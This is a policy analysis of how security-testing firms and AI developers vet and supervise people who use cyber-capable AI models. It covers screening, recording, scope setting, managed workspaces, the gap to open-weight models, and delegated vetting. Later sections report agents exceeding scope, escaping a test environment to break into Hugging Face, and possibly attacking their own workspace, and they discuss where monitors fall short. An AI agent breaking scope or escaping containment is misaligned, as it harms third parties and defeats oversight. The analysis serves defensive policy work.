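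OpenAI's terms for organisations are in English on a Telugu-language application page that still uses the name Trusted Access for Cyber. An organisation promises that its application is accurate and must tell OpenAI about material changes or suspected misuse of its accounts. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

The organisation also agrees to cover certain costs to OpenAI if a third party makes a claim over use of the organisation's accounts that broke the terms, and the usual limits on liability don't apply. This could give a large firm a stronger reason to supervise its staff than an attestation would, because one dishonest tester could cost it a great deal of money. It would do little to deter a criminal who had set up a company with no assets.

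In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it doesn't expect its requirements for identification and professional information to prevent all misuse. It expects them to reduce the risk "meaningfully" when combined with its other safeguards, but gives no figures.

### Synack, Anthropic and OpenAI compared

According to their published processes, Synack vets individual researchers more closely than Anthropic or OpenAI does. Of the three, only Synack says it interviews applicants and tests their skills itself.

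In the table, "Not stated" means that the company's application pages and guides don't answer the question.

| | Synack | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill test | Capture-the-flag contest, which some certificate holders skip | No test listed; Red Team applicants show certificates, credits or other proof | Not stated |
| Identity check | Official document | Photo ID and perhaps a selfie; registration details for organisations | Government ID for individuals; business check for organisations if requested |
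| Background check | Outside providers search records, which vary by country | Employers attest to it for Red Team and Specialized Access; none listed for Defense | Not stated |
| Interview | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Authorisation of targets | Synack and the client agree the scope before the test | In-house and government red teams confirm that someone approves each test in advance | Users agree to test only systems they own or have permission to test |
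| What the company records | All testing traffic that passes through its gateway | Prompts and outputs, unless the organisation has an exemption | Prompts and outputs, unless the organisation arranges zero data retention |
| Human review of suspicious activity | Not stated | Required by default for automated flags | Not stated |
| Who operates the controls | Synack runs the gateway and desktops | Anthropic runs the filters and account limits; employers run the devices, networks and background checks | OpenAI runs the filters and address list; employers run single sign-on and assign access |
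| How access ends | Synack removes the researcher; clients can pause a test | Anthropic narrows or withdraws access if it sees a breach of its policies | OpenAI suspends or ends access at its discretion; individuals can also lose it by weakening their account security |

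## What changes when the controlled thing is an AI model

The case for applying Synack's arrangement to AI tools depends on five premises:

1. Screening excludes, or recording deters, a useful share of the people who would misuse the tool.
2. Whoever keeps the record can see the acts that do harm.
3. Someone with authority over the target has defined what is in scope.
4. Somebody can recognise a violation in time to limit the damage.
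5. Misusers can't easily get an equally capable tool elsewhere.

Some of these matter more than others. Screening does some good even if nobody ever reads the records. But records help to stop someone only if they cover the harmful act, there is a scope to judge it by and somebody notices in time, so premises 2, 3 and 4 work together or not at all. If premise 5 fails, the others achieve little, because anyone the programme stops can switch to another tool. As a rough formula:

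share of misuse prevented = (1 − r) × (d + (1 − d) × v × s × t)

Here d is the share of would-be misusers that screening or fear of detection stops. For those not stopped, v is the chance that the record covers the harmful act, s is the chance that a scope exists to judge the act by, and t is the chance that somebody recognises the violation in time. Finally, r is the share of stopped misusers who switch to an equally good tool.

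Suppose, using invented numbers, that d is 60%, v is 50%, s is 80% and t is 50%. If nobody can switch, the programme prevents 68% of misuse. Perfect records, with v at 100%, would raise that only to 76%. But if half of the misusers can switch, the 68% falls to 34%. The formula treats the terms as independent, but better records might also deter more people.

### Watching the tool and watching the target

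In their patent, Kaplan and Kuhr put the monitoring between the researcher's computer and the network under test, so Synack can see where an attack goes. An AI developer's monitoring sits between the researcher and the model, so the developer can see what the researcher asks for and what the model produces, but usually not where the researcher uses the output.

Synack's gateway and an AI model's developer can each record some activity that the other misses. If a researcher spends a week writing an exploit offline, the gateway records only the finished attack. If a model helped with the work, its developer would have a record of the whole week, including the failed drafts. But the developer can't track the exploit once the researcher saves it to a laptop, and only someone monitoring the target's network can tell what happens next.

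The developer sees more when the model works as an agent, running commands itself and reading the results. In the example OpenAI published in May, GPT-5.5-Cyber planned to build a list of targets from the domain in the prompt, and retrieved the operating system's name and version from the test machine it took over. All of that passes through the model, so the developer could record it.

This still doesn't establish whose machine it was. The address may be a private one that thousands of organisations reuse, or a label that the user's own computer assigns. A dishonest user can also have the model build the exploit against a practice machine, then run it later by hand. Writing the exploit is the hard part, and running it may take a few seconds and no AI.

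The developer can also spot a possible violation earlier than a gateway operator can, because it sees the request before the exploit exists. That leaves plenty of time to act, but the request is ambiguous because honest testers make the same one. The operator gets a much clearer signal, such as traffic to an address outside the scope, but only after the attack has begun.

### Screening people for a stronger tool

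Screening could achieve more for an AI tool than it does for Synack. A skilled thief rejected by Synack can still attack the same company from home, but an unskilled thief rejected by OpenAI can't write an exploit until they find another tool that can.

However, a misuser who gets through also gains more. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. The version for Daybreak Blue users responded to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is for Daybreak Red users, responded to 95%. Blue removes the filters that screen security requests, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, so the model's own training presumably accounts for most of Blue's remaining refusals.

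Honest penetration testers need the model's answers, so a high response rate isn't a fault. But a misuser who gets through screening can also use the model's full abilities with few refusals. If the tool lets each misuser attack ten times as many organisations, screening has to remove 90% of misusers just to keep total harm from rising.

The evidence doesn't yet settle whether recording deters people from misusing these tools, because the hospital and restaurant studies mostly covered petty offences. A thief using a stolen account has little reason to worry about the records, and one who plans ahead can stick to requests that any tester might make.

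Vetting people also does nothing to prevent misalignment, which here means that a model does things its user didn't intend. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI as saying that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment". Synack can assume that the person it interviewed chooses each attack, but if that person leaves an agent running unattended, the interview is no evidence of what the agent will do.

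### Who sets the scope

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, its newest security model, to stay within "the scope that researchers set", according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace said the company wanted the model to be good at following instructions about what to touch and what to leave alone, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports.

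This training should help an honest tester, because an agent could otherwise stray from a client's test server into its payroll system. It doesn't protect others from a dishonest tester, who can list a third party's server as in scope. At Synack, the client agrees to the scope beforehand, so someone other than the tester has approved the targets.

Anthropic gets closer to this for work on clients' systems, which it calls external use and approves separately from work on a firm's own systems. A testing firm has to explain how its service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and it has to name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. But Anthropic approves the service as a whole, and its guide doesn't require a list of each client's systems, so the firm still decides which addresses its staff attack.

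Developers could ask the target's owner directly. Companies that issue website security certificates already do something similar by having the applicant place a code on the site or in the domain's records. A developer could require the same proof before its model runs an exploit against a public address. The check would be harder for machines on a private network or systems the client rents from somebody else. It would also cover only attacks the model runs itself, not exploits the user copies and runs by hand.

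### One exploit under four arrangements

Suppose a hospital's staff work from home through a remote-access appliance, a device that checks their logins and lets them into the network. The manufacturer has disclosed a flaw in the appliance and released a fix. The hospital hires a verified tester to find out whether an attacker could break in, and she wants a working exploit for the flaw. Many other organisations haven't installed the fix on the same appliance, so her exploit would work on theirs too.

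| Arrangement | Who is identified | What the operator can see | What the operator can stop | What can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account monitoring by the developer | The tester, or only her employer | Requests, answers and any commands the model runs | Requests to the model, or the whole account | The exploit and the hospital's data |
| Network gateway alone | The tester | Her attack on the hospital, but not how she wrote the exploit | Traffic that passes through the gateway | The exploit and the hospital's data |
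| Managed workspace containing the model | The tester | Requests, code, commands and traffic | Requests, file transfers and connections to other targets | Approved files, and whatever she remembers or photographs |
| Open-weight model run locally | Nobody | Nothing, unless she keeps records herself | Nothing | Everything |

With account monitoring, the researcher works on her own laptop and the developer stores her conversation with the model. The developer could refuse her request or close her account. But after she saves the exploit, the developer can't tell whether she runs it against the hospital or a law firm.

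If the gateway is the only control, she can write the exploit with any model she likes. The gateway's operator sees her use it on the hospital's appliance and can cut her off if she starts downloading patient records. She will still have the exploit on her laptop, along with anything she has already downloaded. If she decides to attack the law firm, she will use her home connection, which the operator can't see.

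The managed workspace is the only one of the four that links the request to the target. She writes the exploit there with the model's help, and the firewall lets the workspace connect only to the hospital's appliance. If she aims the exploit at the law firm's address, the connection fails and the attempt is logged under her name. The hospital has to supply the list of allowed addresses, so it also sets the scope, as it should.

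The workspace protects the hospital's data better than it protects the owners of the other appliances. An exploit for an appliance can be as short as a single web request, which the researcher could photograph on the screen or retype at home. Ten thousand patient records would be much harder to take that way.

The firewall also controls only the first connection, from the workspace to the appliance. Once the researcher has taken over the appliance, she may be able to send traffic from it deeper into the hospital's network or back out to the internet. From the workspace, this still looks like traffic to an approved address. The hospital would have to set its own limits on what the appliance can connect to, or the operator would have to inspect the contents of the traffic as well as its address.

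The best restricted models run on their developers' servers, so the workspace needs a second permitted connection that will carry some of the hospital's data. The operator could avoid this by installing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This model would probably be weaker, but the data would stay in one place and the operator could still record every request.

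If she runs the open-weight model on her own equipment instead, she doesn't apply to a programme and no developer reads her requests. This helps an honest tester whose client is nervous, because the hospital's data never reaches an AI company, but a thief would get the same privacy. The owner of the other appliances would have to rely on installing the fix before anyone attacked.

If the two companies matched their records, account monitoring and a gateway together would come fairly close to the workspace in tracking an honest tester's work. The companies could confirm that she asked for the exploit on Monday morning and used it on the hospital that afternoon, but they couldn't rule out that she also used it elsewhere that evening.

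### Work without a client

The workspace works differently for open-source code review, because there is no live target. A researcher downloads a program, looks for flaws with the model's help and tries exploits on a private copy. Nobody needs to consent, since the researcher attacks only their own machine. Once the code and tools are inside the workspace, the operator can block all outbound connections, which is simpler than keeping a list of approved addresses.

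But here the findings themselves are dangerous. CyberScoop reports that GPT-6 found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and wrote exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI reported them all to the software's owners, who fixed them. If a researcher had sold one instead, the buyer might have been able to attack many people. A firewall can't contain that knowledge, because a sentence or two is enough to describe where a flaw is.

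To address this, a rule would have to cover what happens to a finding rather than which systems a researcher may attack. For instance, it could require that nobody but the maintainers hear of a finding until they have a fix. The workspace operator could send each finding to the maintainers automatically, leaving a researcher little time to sell a flaw. Maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, would then have more reports to sort through.

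A provider could also withhold the model and deliver only its results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model is the riskiest kind, and that the risk is much lower if users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. Anthropic's product Claude Security works this way. A customer selects a code repository for Mythos 5 to scan. The customer then gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but can't tell Mythos to turn a flaw into an exploit.

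Restricting the output works well for a company's private code, because flaws in it mainly endanger that company, but it works less well for shared code. Anthropic says the tool scans "code you own", but anyone can copy an open-source library into their own repository, and the announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic would distinguish copied code from code the customer owns. A suggested fix also shows where the flaw is, and the customer could then ask a different model for an exploit. The restriction therefore makes misuse slower and harder but doesn't prevent it.

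Bug bounty research falls between these cases. No client hires the researcher, but the company that runs the bounty usually publishes which systems people may test. Anthropic counts independent bounty work as internal use if the researcher follows the bounty's rules. A workspace operator could copy the published scope into its firewall, which would again separate the person who attacks from the person who decides what they may attack.

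### Agents that act faster than people can review

People can't review everything an agent does. Suppose an agent takes an action every five seconds, or 720 an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one. The operator would need six reviewers for every agent. If software flags 2% of the actions, a reviewer has about 14 per agent to check each hour, which takes seven minutes, so one person could handle eight agents. But nobody looks at the other 98%, and an agent may do something harmful through a series of steps that each look ordinary.

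A firewall doesn't have this problem, because it blocks the 720th connection just as it blocks the first. So for agents, the limit on outbound traffic is probably the most valuable part of the workspace, more so than the recording. The operator can also make an agent wait for approval before it does something hard to reverse. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has added a version of this to GPT-6 Cyber, which checks in with the company more often when a user asks for high-risk behaviour. It is unclear whether a person or a program handles these check-ins.

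If an agent needs approval twenty times a day and each approval takes fifteen minutes, it spends five hours waiting. Testers under a deadline will push to shorten the list of actions that need approval, and reviewers who approve nearly everything may stop reading carefully. The list should therefore be short and cover actions such as changing data on a client's live system, rather than every attempted exploit.

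Training the model to respect its limits also helps, but there is good reason not to rely on it. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent tests of that model found scope violations and gaps in monitoring.

An agent that is good at finding flaws may also find them in the workspace. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm weeks before its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, but staff let the test continue. The alarm came in time, so the failure was the decision to continue. A workspace operator could make some alarms pause the agent automatically, so that it stays stopped unless staff decide to restart it. The firewall and the logs should also run on separate machines,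 with passwords the agent cannot reach.

Human researchers rarely attack the desktop they work on, because Synack would expel them and perhaps call the police. These threats do little to deter a software agent. Synack's workspace was designed to contain data while mostly cooperative people worked with it, so an operator who puts a capable agent inside has to make it contain the agent too.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

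These controls restrict only people who need the restricted model. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that freely available models had caught up enough to make the dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos pointless. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that filters and refusals fail against attackers who control an open-weight model, and that these attackers don't need a very good one. A low success rate is still profitable if an agent can try thousands of targets cheaply.

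Open-weight models come with safeguards, but users can remove them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that after a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Refusal training is often easy to reverse. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist clever prompts well.

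How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the restricted ones. AISI estimated the gap in July 2026 by finding the older closed model that each open one matched. On 70 short security tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

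Price won't deter many attackers. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress.

The most capable restricted models were further ahead on writing exploits. In a joint test that July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked the open-weight Kimi K3 to write complete exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. This benchmark, ExploitBench, resembles the hospital tester's task because the model starts from a flaw that somebody has already found. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

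Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress. Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100%. But V8 is one of the most heavily defended pieces of software, and a flaw in a neglected appliance may be far easier to exploit. A thief who wants to attack the hospital might not need a better model than Kimi K3.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who has many such networks to target.

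Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives an idea of how quickly this is changing. Irregular tests AI models' hacking abilities, and at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the company's set of long attack scenarios. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so some months later.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is more capable. Moonshot, which developed both models, released it in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

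Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot tried to limit the danger by removing hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. Removed knowledge is harder to restore than a refusal is to remove, but general programming skill can make up for much of it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% for the model on a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

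Few people could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on a laptop. Moonshot calls it "3T-class", which suggests about three trillion parameters, and these would need roughly 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A criminal would have to rent servers or use a hosting company, which might ask for a name and a payment card. That leaves some trace, but a server company has no particular reason to check the output of a customer's model.

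The restricted models have also kept improving. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two newest Astra models have beaten the hardest network AISI had built. Uren's argument therefore goes too far for the strongest models, which can do things that no downloadable model can do yet.

A head start of even a few months can be valuable. OpenAI's models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). If defenders get such a model four to seven months before criminals do, they can find and fix many of the flaws that criminals would later have found with their own.

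Premise 5 therefore holds for a limited time at each level of ability. If the gap stays at four to seven months, restricting a model for a year keeps its abilities from most criminals for only those first months. The premise fails soonest for attacks on poorly defended organisations, where an older model is good enough, and holds longest for finding new flaws in well-defended software.

Developers could set stricter checks on abilities that downloadable models lack. They have a strong case for putting GPT-6.2 Astra's most dangerous abilities behind vetting and a managed workspace. But if they applied the same checks to help that Kimi K3.1 Pro gives just as well, they would stop few capable criminals. They would also give honest testers a good reason to download Kimi and work where nobody keeps a record.

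## Letting a testing firm vet and supervise the users

An AI developer could approve one testing firm and let the firm decide who uses the model, instead of checking every tester itself. The firm would vet its people, give them accounts and a place to work, and record what they do. For the hospital test, OpenAI or Anthropic would verify Synack, Synack would choose the researcher, and the hospital would tell Synack which systems she may attack.

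Delegation lets the company that has the relevant information make some of the decisions. A testing firm knows which systems its clients have agreed to have tested, and it may have seen a tester work for years. However, the developer has to trust the firm to use what it knows, and one careless firm could let in many dishonest users at once.

### What Synack says about its access

Synack says it belongs to both OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak Access, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. It says its "researchers and AI agents use the most capable cyber models available" and that this lets it run more effective tests and cover more of its clients' systems. It doesn't name its tier in either programme or say how many of the Red Team's 1,500 members have access.

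GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses nearly all requests for advanced security work from users on the Daybreak Blue tier. If Synack has only that tier, its researchers get little extra help with writing exploits.

Synack also presents its membership of the two programmes as a sign that it is trusted. The developers presumably ran some checks on the company, but Anthropic's lowest tier has modest requirements, and Escape, another security testing company, announced on consecutive days that it had joined both programmes. Membership is therefore weak evidence that either developer examined how Synack vets freelancers.

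In *AI Pentesting with Expert Human Validation*, Synack says that Sara, its AI testing agent, uses Anthropic's Claude through Google's cloud. One version of its article on trusted access instead describes Sara as "multimodel", able to send each problem to the model that handles it best. Synack says that in its early data one model did better on logic flaws in programming interfaces and another on chains of steps that bypass a login, but it gives no figures. Both descriptions could be accurate if Synack added other models later.

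Synack's and Anthropic's statements about data are harder to reconcile. Synack tells clients that the models behind Sara don't retain their data. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its programme, and its exemption for some organisations covers only internal use. Organisations that reach Claude through Google Cloud Agent Platform also have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic. Sara may run on Claude with the ordinary restrictions, Synack may have written its answer before the current rules took effect, or Synack may have a separate agreement. If Sara does use the looser restrictions on clients' systems, Synack should explain which company keeps the prompts, because a developer needs those records to look for past misuse.

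### What a firm may do for its clients

Approval for the programme doesn't by itself let a firm use Claude on clients' systems. The firm has to apply again for each service or product it offers, and Anthropic sorts these into three types:

| Type | What the client gets | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managed service | Finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed; the client never prompts the model or sees its raw output | Open to applications |
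| Constrained product | A defensive tool built on the model; the client can't direct the model or see its raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Any other product for clients, such as one that lets them prompt the model | Not yet available |

Anthropic aims to decide on the first two types in about a week. A firm that serves clients without approval breaks the programme's terms and may lose its access.

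These rules keep the model away from clients, which makes sense because Anthropic has verified the firm but not its clients. But the rules depend heavily on the firm's staff, who can prompt the model directly. Anthropic wrote in August that it and its partners both have measures to check that the model stays within its intended scope when it runs inside a partner's product, but it didn't explain how they divide this work.

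A test by Synack's human researchers looks like a managed service, since the hospital would receive a report and never use the model. Sara is harder to classify. Anthropic's rules, in an earlier version from October, counted a tool as a product if clients used it at all, "even if they can only trigger or configure it". Synack has an "Assessment Creation Wizard", so clients may be able to set up tests themselves. If they can also start Sara, it would be a product under that wording, and the Defense Access category for products doesn't cover an agent that carries out attacks. If Synack's staff start each run and review the results, Sara would fit the managed-service category better. Anthropic has since dropped the wording about triggering, so Sara's category depends on how Anthropic interprets its current rules.

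OpenAI separates client work more sharply, limiting ordinary Daybreak access to an organisation's own security work and excluding "externally offered security services". It lets users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. So a bank could apparently test a supplier's system with the supplier's consent, but a testing firm couldn't sell the supplier the same test.

For customer-facing work, OpenAI directs firms to its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. Partners can build the model into a product that returns "curated outputs", or offer a managed service. OpenAI says that in the latter, the partner's trained staff remain "hands-on-keyboard" and customers receive the outcome. OpenAI's engineers help partners build and validate their services, including the safeguards.

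OpenAI says the partner keeps access to the model and doesn't pass it to the customer. The partner and the customer set the boundaries of each job together, and safeguards such as logging and human oversight depend on the work. That flexibility is reasonable, because a review of a customer's code needs less supervision than an attack on its live network. But OpenAI hasn't published minimum safeguards for every penetration test, so outsiders can't tell whether a partner's testers work under anything like Synack's controls.

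When OpenAI expanded the partner programme in August, it named 16 companies, including the testing firms NCC Group and SpecterOps. Synack wasn't among them, but the list was incomplete. If Synack has only ordinary Daybreak access, OpenAI's current rules don't let it use that access in tests it sells to clients.

*OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) advises service providers to settle which systems they may test and who can authorise advanced actions before adding Daybreak to a service. It also recommends keeping enough records to review what the model did. Besides its network recordings, Synack would need to keep researchers' prompts and the model's answers, or be able to get them from the developer, because they show how a researcher came to make an attack.

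### Fitting 1,500 freelancers into 75 seats

Anthropic's Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, which would cover 5% and less than 2% of Synack's researchers. Every administrator of the organisation's account also takes up a seat. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, going over the limit cuts off the workspaces assigned to the programme until the organisation is back under it. Adding one researcher too many could therefore cut off everyone else in the middle of a test.

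In Synack's sample display of a single test, 63 researchers had signed up, which would nearly fill the 75 Red Team seats. Synack could reassign the seats for each test. But Anthropic lets a firm add only people from the team named in its application, and it doesn't say whether a firm could name a pool of 1,500 and rotate the seats among them.

The limit also reduces risk. If 1.4% of admitted researchers are harmful, as in the earlier invented example, the full pool would contain about 21 harmful people, while 75 chosen at random would include about one. Synack could do better than random by picking researchers with long records of good work and few complaints. This is probably the best argument for delegation, because Synack has seen how these people behave on real clients' systems, while a developer would mostly have their documents. Rotating the seats through the whole pool would give up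 much of this advantage.

Anthropic says that in a managed service "your staff" use Claude, but it is also unclear whether that includes Synack's researchers, who are independent contractors. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. That works for a bank that hires Synack, but not for Synack itself, because its freelancers have no firm to apply for them and individuals can't apply for Red Team Access. If Anthropic doesn't count contractors as staff, Synack's researchers can't get Red Team Access.

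The researchers could apply for Defense Access as individuals, but that access doesn't cover authorised penetration tests or work for a client. Synack would also have no control over their accounts.

If contractors do count, Synack could probably meet most of the controls that Anthropic asks firms to attest to:

| Requirement | How Synack could meet it | What is still unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
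| Company-domain accounts | Give each user a Synack email address and close it when they leave | Whether Anthropic accepts such accounts for freelancers |
| Organisation-controlled devices | Have researchers use the model only on Synack's remote desktops | Whether a remote desktop counts as a device |
| Outbound network controls | Limit what the desktop can connect to | How strict Synack's present limits are |
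| Background checks | Use the checks it already requires | Whether searches that vary by country are enough |
| Phishing-resistant login | Issue hardware keys | Whether researchers already use them |

An email address is easy to issue and works as well for a contractor as for an employee. If Synack removes a researcher, it can close the account the same day.

Devices are a harder case, because freelancers reach Synack's desktop from personal laptops. If the rule is meant to keep prompts, code and exploits on machines the firm can inspect and wipe, the remote desktop works well. But a hacker who had taken over the laptop could watch the screen and perhaps type commands during a session. Specialized Access also requires malware protection on managed devices, which Synack could install on its desktops but not easily on laptops it doesn't own. It could instead lend each approved researcher a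 locked-down laptop. At $1,000 each, 75 laptops would cost $75,000, so the seat limit makes this much more practical than equipping the whole pool.

The desktop helps only if researchers can't use the model anywhere else, because Synack's network limits and recordings won't cover what a researcher does with the same account at home. If Synack put only the addresses of its managed workspaces on OpenAI's address list for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI would reject API requests to the model from anywhere else. For people who log in through a website or app, Synack could set single sign-on, which OpenAI requires for Daybreak Red, to refuse logins from outside the workspace.

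Synack could avoid much of this by giving the model only to Sara. In a July press release, Synack (2026) said that Red Team researchers check Sara's findings. A small group of employees could run Sara while freelancers checked its results. The freelancers would still see dangerous findings, but they couldn't prompt the model for more.

The drawback is that researchers couldn't use the model on the problems Sara can't handle. Synack says Sara can't yet test internal networks or systems that require multi-factor login. A client would need a human for those tests, and a human with a strong model might find more.

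### Who could notice misuse, and who could stop it

Suppose the hospital's tester decides to use her exploit on a law firm. Several organisations could notice part of what she does:

| Organisation | What it could notice | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer | A suspicious request or command from her account | Refuse it, or cut off her account or the whole firm |
| Synack | A connection outside the agreed scope, or files leaving the desktop | Close her desktop, pause the test or remove her |
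| Hospital | Unusual activity on its own systems | Block Synack's addresses or pause the test |
| Law firm | An attack from an address it doesn't recognise | Block the attack and call the police |

If she has the model attack the law firm from Synack's workspace, Synack's firewall could block the connection. The developer is better placed to notice a researcher who spends weeks asking for exploits unrelated to her assigned tests, but only if it knows what those tests are.

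With the work divided this way, each company might leave a problem to the other. A reviewer at Anthropic might see a request for an exploit from Synack's account and assume that Synack had approved it. Synack might ignore the prompts because it expected Anthropic's filters to catch the bad ones. The companies should therefore specify in their contract which of them reviews which records, and how quickly.

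If she photographs the exploit and runs it from home, neither Synack nor the developer sees the attack. The law firm sees it but has no reason to connect it with Synack. Investigators could try to match a recording of the attack with exploits in either company's records. That might identify her after the attack if the exploit was distinctive and the company had kept its records.

Anthropic's experience shows how a contractor can undermine a restricted release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a group gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also used leaked information to guess where the model was. It had used the model continuously since the release, though apparently not for cyberattacks, and still had access at the time of the report. According to The Next Web, the group gave Bloomberg a live demonstration,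 and Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's environment.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", so it may have learned of the access from journalists. The contractor was working for Anthropic and wasn't an approved customer like Synack, so the incident wasn't a testing firm's failure to supervise its users. But people Anthropic had never vetted could use its most restricted model through the contractor's environment, and a testing firm's account would need protection against the same kind of access.

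### What the developer would need from the firm

An attestation that Synack checks its researchers gives the developer a promise but not much ability to supervise anyone. To do that, it would need at least:

- a permanent identifier for each researcher, so that it can follow one person's requests across accounts and tests
- a reference for the current test, with its approved targets and dates
- immediate notice when the firm suspends or removes someone, and why
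- prompt reports of suspected misuse, with the relevant records
- regular figures on misuse, including the number of active users and hours of use
- a right to inspect the firm's controls and test them without warning

Software could use the test reference to check each command against the approved targets before the model runs it. Synack would supply the list of targets from its agreement with the client, and the researcher couldn't edit it. Different clients can use the same private addresses, so the software would also have to know which client's network the workspace was connected to.

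Synack could identify each researcher to the developer by a code and reveal the name only during an investigation. But if every firm used its own codes, a researcher expelled from one could join another without the developer noticing. To prevent this, the developer could verify each researcher's identity itself and leave the skill tests, interviews and daily supervision to the firm. OpenAI and Anthropic already run identity checks for individual users, so checking 75 people would add little work.

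The inspections should include mock thefts, like those Synack could stage for itself, and requests for exploits unrelated to the researcher's test. A firm that caught two of twenty attempts should probably get fewer seats than one that caught eighteen, regardless of what each had attested.

Finally, the developer has to give the firm a reason to report its own failures. If Synack could lose access for all its researchers by reporting one dishonest one, its managers would be tempted to remove that person quietly. The developer could promise that if a firm reports misuse within, say, three days, only the people involved will normally be suspended during the investigation. It could then expel only firms that hide misuse or keep failing to stop it.

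## Who is shut out and what recording costs

Checks that stop dishonest applicants also turn away honest ones. In the earlier invented example, a skill test and a background check stopped about 19 of the 20 harmful applicants but also rejected about 884 of the 980 harmless ones, or about 47 harmless people for every harmful one stopped.

Most of the 884 failed the skill test. Synack has good reason to reject them, since its clients pay for skilled testers. An AI developer has less reason to do so, because a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program and can't write an exploit by hand may gain more from a capable model than an expert would.

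Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many applicants it refuses. Anthropic wrote in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from before the October relaunch, that it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". OpenAI said in April that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals, but calculating a refusal rate would also require the number who applied.

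### Honest people without the right papers

Developers can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they rely on signs that are easier to check. Certificates cost money and mostly test skill. An employer can supervise its staff, but DigitalMint employed Martino while he was betraying its clients. A self-employed researcher has no employer to vouch for her. References favour people whose past clients are willing to talk. Someone who has always worked under strict confidentiality agreements may be unable to show any contracts or reports.

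A researcher who has worked alone for ten years, finding flaws in browsers and reporting them all to the makers, could get only Defense Access from Anthropic. That would let her use its Mythos models to judge whether a browser crash is a security problem, but not to develop an exploit to prove it. Exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is for organisations. OpenAI admits a few individuals to its equivalent tier as exceptions, but doesn't publish what they have to show to qualify.

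This restriction also affects defensive work. According to a July 2026 report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the testing firm NCC Group, argues that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An attacker may have no way to reach the faulty code, or the flaw may appear only in a rare configuration.

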